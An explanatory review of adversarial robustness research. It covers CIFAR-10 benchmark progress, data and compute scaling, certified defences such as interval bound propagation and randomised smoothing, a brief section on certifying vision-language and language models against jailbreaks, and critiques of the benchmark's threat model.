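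Between June 2017 and October 2020, the best score rose by about 22 points, or 6.5 a year. Over the next three and a half years it rose by less than eight points, or 2.2 a year, and then the leaderboard's top score did not change for two years. Measuring progress in points may exaggerate the slowdown, since fewer errors were left to remove in the later period. But the share of remaining errors eliminated each year also halved, from about 14% up to October 2020 to about 7% between then and the 2024 record.

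Mądry and colleagues wrote in 2017 that secure neural networks were "within reach". In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still describe robustness to small changes of this kind as an open problem after a decade of research.

### Has anyone beaten the record?

Several add-ons appear to have passed 73.71%, but none has clearly done so. MeanSparse, from June 2024, modifies the activations inside a trained network. Applied to the record network, it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it with BPDA lowered this to 73.10%, below the network's score without the add-on. In the MeanSparse paper, the same thing happened with an older network. Its AutoAttack score rose from 71.07% to 72.08% with the add-on, but the adapted attack lowered it to 68.94%.

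*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.32% robust accuracy. The system adds random noise to each image, then repeatedly applies a filter that smooths flat areas but keeps edges. When the attack averaged over the noise, the score was 73.00%. The leaderboard's rules also exclude the system because it behaves randomly, and Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter partly masks gradients. Its efficiency is a stronger result. The network is half the size of the record holder and took about 35% as much computation to train, but it lost more clean accuracy, scoring 90.12%.

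*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports a larger gain. It replaces the record network's final layer with one that compares the network's internal summary of an image with a typical summary for each class. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4% on a quarter of the test images, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The new layer includes a hard choice between classes that gives an attacker no reliable gradient, so the author, Kai Wang, designed a special attack to test it. The 76.4% can't count as a record until someone else runs a similar test, because an adapted attack erased MeanSparse's entire gain.

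### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. In their artificial task, each class is a cloud of points around its own centre, and the noise in each coordinate is much larger than the distance between the centres along that coordinate. One labelled example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates. That square root is about 55 for 3,072 coordinates, although the exact requirement also depends on the budget and on constants in the proof.

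A classifier trained on one example gives each coordinate a very noisy weight. The errors in these weights mostly cancel out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make them add up, much as the fast gradient sign method adds up many small changes. More examples make each weight more accurate and leave the attacker less to exploit.

Yang and colleagues found a 50-point gap between accuracy on attacked training images and attacked test images, which suggests a similar shortage of data on CIFAR-10. Extra data helps even without reliable labels because much of what the network has to learn is to give the same prediction for an image before and after an attack. The second term of TRADES trains for this consistency without using the label.

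RobustBench lists several versions of the WideResNet-70-16, and comparing them shows how much the training data matters. The table gives the lowest robust accuracy, in percent, that any test has found for each.

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Year | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| Real photographs | 2021 | 92.23 | 66.56 |
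| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 50 million synthetic, better generator | 2023 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Training methods also changed over these years, so data alone doesn't explain the 13.5-point gain. But the 2023 network beat the 2021 network trained on 100 million synthetic images while using half as many, which suggests that image quality matters as well as quantity.

The synthetic images come from generative models trained on CIFAR-10 itself, and the leaderboard doesn't count them as extra data. They give the classifier an almost unlimited supply of plausible pictures that it has not yet memorised. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on synthetic images alone, and it still reached 71.7% robust and 93.27% clean accuracy.

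### Overfitting and the cost of attacking every image

Memorisation is a particular problem for adversarial training. An ordinary network can usually keep training long after it has learned its training set without getting worse on new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found robust overfitting in adversarially trained networks. The networks' accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training, shortly after the learning rate is first reduced, and then falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising.

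When training was stopped at peak robust accuracy, plain PGD training did about as well as TRADES. The PGD network scored 53.42% on the leaderboard and TRADES scored 53.08%, although the PGD network was twice as wide. Some of the earlier progress credited to new losses may therefore have come from when their designers stopped training. To limit overfitting, developers now also average the weights over many training steps and use less certain target labels. Fresh synthetic images remove part of the cause of overfitting, because the network doesn't have to see the same images repeatedly.

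Bartoldson and colleagues ran a ten-step PGD attack inside each training step, and they estimate that this makes a training step take about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. An attack step needs gradients for the pixels but not for the weights, so it takes about two thirds of the compute of an ordinary training step. Ten attack steps therefore take nearly as much compute as seven ordinary training steps, and TRADES then has to process both the original and the altered images.

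Training with attacks that need less compute produces somewhat less robust networks. On the leaderboard, the small network from *Fast is better than free*, which trained with a one-step attack from a random start, scores 43.21%. This is close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' larger network, but thirty points below the record.

More training computation now brings only small gains. A line Stalder and colleagues fitted to published results implies a gain of about 4.2 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, the gain from October 2020 to the 2024 record would correspond to a seventyfold increase in computation.

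New methods have also brought smaller gains when the training images stay the same. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a module that rescales activity inside a ResNet-18, a small image network. The module raised accuracy from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20 steps of PGD, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. Two older modules in the same comparison raised accuracy under PGD and lowered it under AutoAttack. A slightly different version of ResNet-18 trained on 100 million synthetic images scores 58.50% on the leaderboard, so for a small network, more data has helped far more than a new module.

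### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Each input has one feature that matches the label 95% of the time and thousands of others that are each very slightly correlated with the label.

Suppose a classifier can use one strong feature, which gives the right label 95% of the time, and 3,072 weak features. Each weak feature has a mean of +0.054 for one class and −0.054 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all of them gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each weak feature by 0.108 can swap the two classes' means, which makes a classifier that uses this average wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature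 is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on such a task can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

This agrees with the account of non-robust features by Ilyas and colleagues, who came from the same group. It is less clear whether CIFAR-10 resembles the artificial task. In that task, the attacker can make inputs from one class look statistically like inputs from the other, so some loss is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between CIFAR-10 classes and found them too large for an attacker to do this, so the loss on CIFAR-10 may come from how networks learn rather than from the images.

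The leaderboard gives that view some support. Between the first and last rows of its history, clean accuracy rose from 87.14% to 93.68% and robust accuracy rose by 30 points. Better data improved both, but when the data is fixed, developers still usually have to give up some of one to gain the other, as TRADES and Wang's replacement layer both show.

Bunzel found that 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks are on average 12.01 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best undefended classifier. Some of that gap is unrelated to robustness, because the best undefended classifiers use newer designs and sometimes far more training data. The average gap is 7.59 points when the defended networks are compared with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. More than half of those comparisons use a similar design because nobody has published a figure for the exact one, but the gap for exact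 matches is close, at 7.92 points.

On unattacked images, the ten most robust networks are on average 5.85 points less accurate than the best undefended classifier. Their error rate is 6.35% instead of 0.5%, which means more than twelve times as many mistakes. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one reduces this loss. MixedNUTS does this and reaches 95.19% accuracy on unattacked images while still scoring 69.71% under attack. Croce and colleagues also found that robust networks tend to be markedly underconfident, so their stated probabilities are a worse guide to how often they are right.

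### What scaling laws predict

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computation alone would solve the problem. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. Their seven image generators ranged from poor to excellent. In the main experiments nearly every image appeared only once, so that more training always meant new data. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and its training set:

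L = A / Nᵃ + B · (1 + F)ᵘ / Dᵇ + E · (1 + F)ᵛ

L is the TRADES loss on test images, which combines performance with and without an attack. N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. F is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones and is zero for a perfect match. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. The last term doesn't depend on the size of either, but better images can lower it.

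The researchers fitted most of the constants to 40 runs with the best generator, and the two related to image quality to runs with three other generators. The formula predicted the results well for two more generators. It fitted the worst generator badly, and they needed a more complicated formula to cover all seven.

According to the formula, the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same total computation, scored 71.59%, compared with the record holder's 70.69%. With good synthetic images, it is best to increase the size of the network and the amount of data at about the same rate. The 73.71% network was designed on this basis, and training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

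The researchers predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. They estimate that people shown the same attacked images would also score roughly 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, nearly a billion times the computation used for the current record. That is around 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

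Both figures are less certain than they look. The largest run behind the formula used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the estimate extrapolates to four billion times as much compute. The floor is also partly an assumption, because a formula with a constant last term always levels off. The same researchers fitted a simpler law with no floor to results from one generator, and it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, while the main formula puts the floor for that generator at 0.56.

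The choice of curve affects the estimated computation just as much. If the straight line of 4.2 points per tenfold increase continued, a network would reach 90% at about 10²⁵ operations, a hundred thousand times fewer than the scaling law predicts. That estimate is optimistic, because gains normally shrink as a score approaches its limit, and a straight line would eventually pass 100%. Even so, it is nearly ten thousand times the computation used for the 2024 record.

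## What can be guaranteed by proof?

The record robust accuracy of about 74% on CIFAR-10 was measured against known attacks, which can't rule out a better one. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small network and a handwritten 8. The network still classified the image as an 8 after 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts, but an exhaustive search found a change within the same budget that made the network classify it as a 2.

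A robustness certificate proves that no change to an image within a stated budget alters the network's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and that have such a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a proof method can fail on an image that is safe. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound. RobustBench lists one network from 2020 with 32.24% provable accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

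Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a certificate shows an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently classifies a picture of a cat as a dog, the certificate only guarantees that it will also classify nearby versions of the picture as dogs.

In principle, a program can determine for each image whether any permitted change alters the label. But this problem is NP-complete for common networks, and in the worst case the running time of known methods grows exponentially with network size. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tested a leading verifier on an adversarially trained seven-layer network. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.99%, but the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe within its limit of 1,000 seconds. Researchers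 therefore use faster, more conservative proofs and train networks to suit them.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) sends a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and computes x₁ − x₂. The attacker can move each input by up to 0.1, a large budget that keeps the numbers simple.

1. Write each input as a centre and a half-width: 0.6 ± 0.1 and 0.4 ± 0.1.
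2. Compute the neuron's output at the centres: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
3. Multiply each half-width by the size of its weight, ignoring the sign, and add the results: 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.2. The output therefore lies between 0 and 0.4.
4. Apply the neuron's activation function to both ends of the interval. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves this interval unchanged but would turn −0.1 to 0.3 into 0 to 0.3.
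5. Pass the interval to the next layer and repeat until every class has a lowest and a highest possible score.

For a whole layer with weights W and constants b, the new centres c′ and half-widths r′ are

c′ = Wc + b  and  r′ = |W|r

If the lowest possible "cat" score is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted change to the image can alter the label "cat". The calculation covers every permitted version of the image and takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

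The interval is exact for a single neuron, but it becomes too wide in later layers because IBP doesn't account for neurons sharing inputs. Suppose a second neuron computes x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts the first neuron's output from the second's. The result is 2x₂, which lies between 0.6 and 1.0, but IBP gives 0.4 to 1.2, twice the true width. To reach 0.4, x₁ would have to be 0.5 in one neuron and 0.7 in the other at the same time. If every layer doubled the width, the intervals after ten layers would be about a thousand times too wide.

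IBP therefore proves almost nothing about an ordinary network. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to keep the intervals narrow. They computed part of the loss from the worst scores the intervals allow, which are the lowest for the correct class and the highest for the others. They also started with a budget of zero and raised it slowly, because training was otherwise unstable. The best certified accuracy of a single network at 8/255 rose from 21.78% to 32.04%.

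Networks trained with tighter bounds usually do worse than those trained with looser ones. One explanation, cited by Melis and colleagues, is that tighter bounds make the loss change abruptly as the weights change, which makes it harder to minimise.

### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Other designers build networks whose scores cannot change quickly as the image changes. If a network has a Lipschitz constant L for the ℓ∞ norm, changing every colour value by at most ε changes each score by at most Lε. The gap between the top two scores then shrinks by at most 2Lε. With L = 1 and the usual limit of ε = 8/255, a gap of more than 16/255 proves that the label cannot change. Checking this takes a single run of the network.

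A large lead for an ordinary network's top score is weak evidence of robustness, because the network's Lipschitz constant is unknown and probably large. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network's top score leads by 10.2, yet changing the image by a straight-line distance of at most about 0.07 erases that lead. For a network built to have a constant of 1, the answer on the same image provably stays the same under any change up to a distance of about 0.24.

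*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) applies this idea to the benchmark's norm. Each neuron measures the largest difference between its inputs and a stored list of values. If no input changes by more than ε, that difference can't change by more than ε either, so the uncertainty doesn't grow from layer to layer as it does with IBP. This network reached 35.42% certified accuracy. SortNet, a more flexible relative from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), reached 40.39%.

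### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network at all. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, has the network classify them all, and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every colour value. If the network gives the top label to a share pA of all possible noisy copies and the runner-up to a share pB, no change shorter than

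R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the majority label. R is a straight-line distance. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out that the two-class classifier that loses the most votes from a given shift has a flat boundary at right angles to it. That classifier's vote for the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers the vote from 90% to 75% at worst, and lowering it to 50% takes a shift of at least 0.64. The proof requires no assumptions about the network, so it applies to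 networks of any size.

A radius of 0.64 gives much less protection than the CIFAR-10 benchmark requires. If an attacker changes all 3,072 colour values equally, each can move by only 0.64/√3,072, or about 3/255. Covering changes of 8/255 in every value requires a radius of 1.74. At σ = 0.5, the network would have to give the top label to about 99.975% of noisy copies, or all but one in 4,000. With pA still at 90%, σ would have to be about 1.36, more than the full range of a colour value.

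Other kinds of noise don't remove this difficulty. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise giving an ℓ∞ guarantee for every possible network must have a standard deviation that grows with the square root of the number of input values. They conclude that the noise would hide the useful information in large enough images. This may be too pessimistic for photographs, since Cohen and colleagues show that a larger version of the same picture remains recognisable under stronger noise. CIFAR-10 images are too small to have this advantage.

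Nobody can compute pA exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a conservative lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the largest radius this method can certify is about 3.8σ.

### Ready-made diffusion models as denoisers

Smoothing needs a network that recognises very noisy pictures, and Cohen and colleagues trained one specially. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead put a ready-made diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. Their method adds noise, sets the diffusion model to match that amount of noise, has it estimate the clean picture in one step, and classifies the result. It repeats this to collect the votes. A single step worked better than the usual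 gradual denoising, probably because the gradual process adds fresh noise and details that were not in the original.

Smoothing's guarantee, unlike DiffPure's measured robustness, holds no matter how well an attacker computes gradients. The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for the original method and for the diffusion method with a classifier also trained on denoised images.

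| Straight-line radius | Equal change to every colour value | Original smoothing | With diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2/255 | 61.0 | 79.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 43.0 | 65.5 |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 22.0 | 35.5 |

On ImageNet, the diffusion method certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, 14 points more than any earlier method. In the slides for *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini called certified robustness on ImageNet the result that surprised him most. The gains were largest at small radii. At a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, some older methods that trained the classifier specially for smoothing still did better, though all of them were below 40%. Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so none of these methods would reach 40% at 1.74, the radius needed to cover 8/255.

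### Certified accuracy at 8/255

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of networks certified for the benchmark's usual budget. The networks in the first and last rows use bound propagation, and those in the SortNet rows limit how fast their scores can change.

| Year | Network | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Five-layer network | 44.73 | 32.24 |
| 2022 | SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 |
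| 2023 | SortNet with synthetic images | 54.75 | 41.78 |
| 2026 | Seven-layer network with a robust teacher | 53.69 | 35.84 |

The 2026 result by Melis and colleagues is the best for standard ReLU networks, but the highest published figure overall appears to be the 41.78% from 2023. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues achieved it in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* by adding 10 million synthetic images to SortNet's training data. One million images gave almost the same score. They did not try a larger SortNet because the computation it needs grows with the square of its width.

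The best certified score is about 32 points below the best score under attack. Loose proofs explain little of this gap, at least for the network that Melis and colleagues trained, whose certified accuracy is less than a point below the 36.69% it scored under AutoAttack. Its teacher was the adversarially trained network that the verifier could not certify. Both have the same seven-layer design, so comparing them shows roughly how much accuracy a network loses when it is trained to be provable: about 5 points under AutoAttack and 20 points on unaltered images. The teacher is itself about 32 points below the record under attack, which suggests that most of the gap exists because the record network is larger and was trained on more data.

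Some certified scores are much higher because they use a smaller budget. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports 70.6% certified accuracy for a straight-line radius of 36/255. Spread evenly over the image, that is less than one colour level per value. When an attacker could move every value by 8/255, the same network's accuracy fell to 21.0%. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this kind of certificate to networks with billions of weights, but only for small straight-line distances. Without extra training images, making the network larger raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

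A certificate also depends on the program that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe a check that found exploitable errors in a published certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of handwritten digits, even though adversarial examples existed within the certified distance. A common shortcut is to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant from below. If the estimate is too low, the claimed radius is too large.

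### Large models and open-ended answers

Large language models and vision-language models are transformers, which rely on a component called attention. Attention multiplies parts of its input by each other, so no fixed constant limits how fast its output can change, just as the slope of x² has no upper limit. Researchers have built modified versions with such a limit, but according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of ordinary image networks.

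Smoothing only needs to query a model, so it can be used on models with attention, but it relies on votes among a small number of possible answers. If every different text counts as a separate class, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers. Two noisy copies of an image might produce the same refusal in different words, and their votes would then count for different classes.

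In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept a harmful request fixed and added noise to the accompanying image. They had a second language model sort the vision-language model's answers into "harmful" and "harmless", then certified the majority verdict. With 100 noisy copies per image, the certified radius was about half as large as with 10,000. On four processors, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000.

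The certificate covers changes to the image but not to the words of the request. It also depends on the judge. Seferis and colleagues prove that it remains valid even if the judge is wrong up to half the time, but they assume that both kinds of mistake are equally common. Suppose 45% of the answers are harmless, and the judge passes all of those and 20% of the harmful ones. It then labels 56% of the answers harmless, so the method can certify that most answers are harmless when most are harmful.

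Text is harder to smooth than images because Gaussian noise can't be added to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) argues that certificates for language models therefore need a different mathematical basis. SmoothLLM, an early attempt, randomly changes characters in a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attack success rates fall gradually instead, and replaced the assumption with probabilities estimated from known attacks. The new guarantee may not hold for an attack that behaves differently.

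Brau and colleagues also describe certificates for text that hold for up to a fixed number of edits. These suit a classifier whose input should keep its meaning after the edits, but a person trying to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot can rewrite the whole prompt. This is one reason to look for guarantees in the software around a model instead.

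## Does the CIFAR-10 benchmark measure the right thing?

The CIFAR-10 benchmark is based on the assumption that a picture still shows the same thing after an attacker changes each colour value by at most 8/255, so a good classifier should give it the same label. Critics object that some attacked pictures no longer show the labelled object, that the 8/255 limit excludes many changes people would find harmless, and that real attackers do not work this way.

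### Attacked pictures that no longer show their label

If an attack turns a picture of a horse into a picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. Bartoldson and colleagues checked how often this happens with their record network, which gets 2,629 of the 10,000 test images wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions, rated their confidence as low or high, and then labelled the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

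The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. This left 727 images invalid, about 28% of the network's failures. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network, often because the attack had added features of a bird, a deer or a dog. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clearly.

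Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. On average, people correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the ceiling that the scaling laws predict for networks. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that no classifier can reach 100% under the current rules.

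These figures are rough because there were only three raters, all from the research team. The 90.46% is probably too high, because people average only 93.91% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. If they did equally well on the 7,371 images that nobody checked, the total would be about 86%. Since the attack targeted the network, neither figure measures how well people would resist an attack designed to fool them.

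The 79.49% score is biased upward, because the raters looked only at images the network had got wrong, so excluding any of them could only raise the score. The network also mislabels about 630 test images without any attack, so some of the "invalid" images may have been blurry to begin with. But the raters were about 25% less accurate on the attacked versions than on the originals, so the attack caused much of the difficulty in recognizing them.

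After this correction, the network still fails on 1,902 images that the raters judged valid. Estimated the same way, human performance on the valid images is 96.46%, 17 points above the network's. Invalid images help explain why a perfect score is out of reach, but they account for only a small part of the gap between the record and human performance.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) avoids the problem by defining adversarial changes differently. It counts a change as adversarial only if the classifier's answer differs from the true label of the *altered* image, whereas the benchmark compares the answer with the label of the original. This definition is better, but applying it requires someone to look at every altered image. The list of 727 can't replace that check, because an attack on another network would produce different images.

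Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues altered a test picture of a horse with the ten-step attack they use in adversarial training, and the result looked like a dog, or a cross between the two. If the attack does the same to some training pictures, the network learns from them under the wrong label.

### How easily small changes mislead people

The benchmark is based on the assumption that small changes to an image don't change what people see in it, and several experiments have tested this. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit. They designed each change to fool ten networks at once, with the networks' input blurred roughly as the eye would blur it. 38 people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and chose between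 two classes, such as cat and dog.

People made more mistakes on these pictures than when the researchers flipped the same pattern of changes upside down before adding it, so poorer picture quality alone does not explain the errors. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an airplane altered towards "dog", and they picked the targeted class more often than chance. People with unlimited time generally still recognised the right object.

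A follow-up by Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used changes of 2/255 to 16/255. Participants compared two altered copies of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, their choices matched the networks' a few percentage points more often than chance. In most comparisons, the photograph didn't show the thing participants were asked about, so the experiments show that people are slightly sensitive to such changes, but not that they misread the pictures.

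*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found a much larger effect by attacking adversarially trained networks. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and sorted it into one of nine animal groups. With the largest changes allowed, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original picture. Changes of the same size made against an ordinary network had almost no effect. Attacks could also steer people towards a chosen animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the pictures for up to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

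That experiment allowed changes up to a straight-line distance of 30 on images with 150,528 colour values. Spread evenly, this is about 20/255 per value, two and a half times the CIFAR-10 limit. The changes also had to be about twice as strong for people to make as many errors as a similar robust network.

These results suggest why attacks on the most robust networks can produce invalid images. An attacker can fool an ordinary network with patterns that mean nothing to people, but many of those patterns don't work on a robust network, so the attacker has to alter features that people use too. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes the same effect on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where successful attacks within 8/255 "not infrequently" also changed what people saw.

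The resemblance between robust networks and people has limits, though. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik and Sipper (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two categories for each. All four classifiers predicted people's answers better than chance, but less well than other people's majority answer did. The same was true of 17 more networks from RobustBench.

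The results of these experiments also depend on their design. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answer options. People had partly been guessing from superficial features such as colour.

### Harmless changes outside the budget

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting an image one pixel to the left, which hardly anyone would notice, is for most images a large change by any of the usual norms. Where a dark pixel is next to one 100 levels brighter, the shift changes a colour value by 100 levels, but the CIFAR-10 budget allows only 8. Brightening the whole picture by 9 levels also exceeds the budget.

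Raising the limit would not solve this. A limit of 100/255 would allow the one-pixel shift, but it would also let an attacker erase most of the detail in many pictures. The current limit already allows hundreds of invalid images while excluding harmless changes, so both its shape and its size are wrong.

A network that resists one kind of change to an image can still fail under another. The network certified against changes of small straight-line (L2) distance did badly when each pixel could change by up to 8/255, and smooth changes beyond the usual budget defeated the DiffPure defense almost completely.

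Changes of colour can reduce accuracy just as much. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that shifted the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 images but kept their brightness. The accuracy of convolutional networks, the standard type for images, fell below 10%.

Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 ImageNet models on changes with no size limit, including blur and other corruptions, artistic versions of objects, and semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over the pictures. The best model misclassified an average of 10.3% of the pictures it had originally labelled correctly, compared with an average of 34.3% across models with conventional supervised training. Six people who saw the patterned pictures stayed above 93% accuracy even with the pattern at its strongest, so the objects were still recognisable.

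Those 36 models had no special training against attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues took three copies of a common network and trained them further, with patterns covering half of the training images. These copies coped better with patterns of a new shape, but the improvement did not carry over to new colours. Critics suspect the same weakness in networks trained only for 8/255.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) considers the opposite failure, in which an image changes a great deal but the model keeps its original answer. The paper calls whether robustness to small changes helps with this failure an open question.

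The main defence of the benchmark is that a network that fails it will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument, while accepting that a limit on pixel changes is a poor match for real threats and that a network can pass such a test without being robust to realistic attacks.

The argument works well for an attacker who can do everything the benchmark allows and more. Someone who uploads a picture to a website can alter every colour value by 8 levels and also rotate or recolour the picture. If small changes alone can fool the site's classifier, testing it against rotations as well cannot make it look safer. The argument works less well for someone who sticks tape on a road sign and cannot control individual pixels in a car's camera, or for someone who has access to neither the model's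 weights nor a good substitute. A classifier that fails the benchmark could still withstand both attackers.

Improving a system's score on the benchmark can also make it worse at its job. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks likewise make more mistakes on unaltered images than standard networks do.

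### Attackers who do not compute gradients

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most papers on defences study "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They sorted attackers by the inputs each is free to submit, and looked for a real system that each kind might attack. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, had earlier helped to invent the fast gradient sign method.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
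|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that does not look or sound suspicious | An advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Any input that carries certain content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

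The CIFAR-10 rules are closest to the first row. The attacker receives a random test image and may alter it only slightly, whereas a spammer writes the message from scratch. People who stream a pirated match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers tolerate obvious changes. Attackers may prefer subtle changes, but Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case in which an attacker needed to make the changes subtle.

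The usual motivating example is a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Signs also blow down in the wind, so carmakers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined what attackers do in practice. The researchers found no case involving adversarial examples or gradients in a public database of AI incidents. They also obtained data from a security company whose detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and in a small sample of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks such as blurred logos and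 misspelt words.

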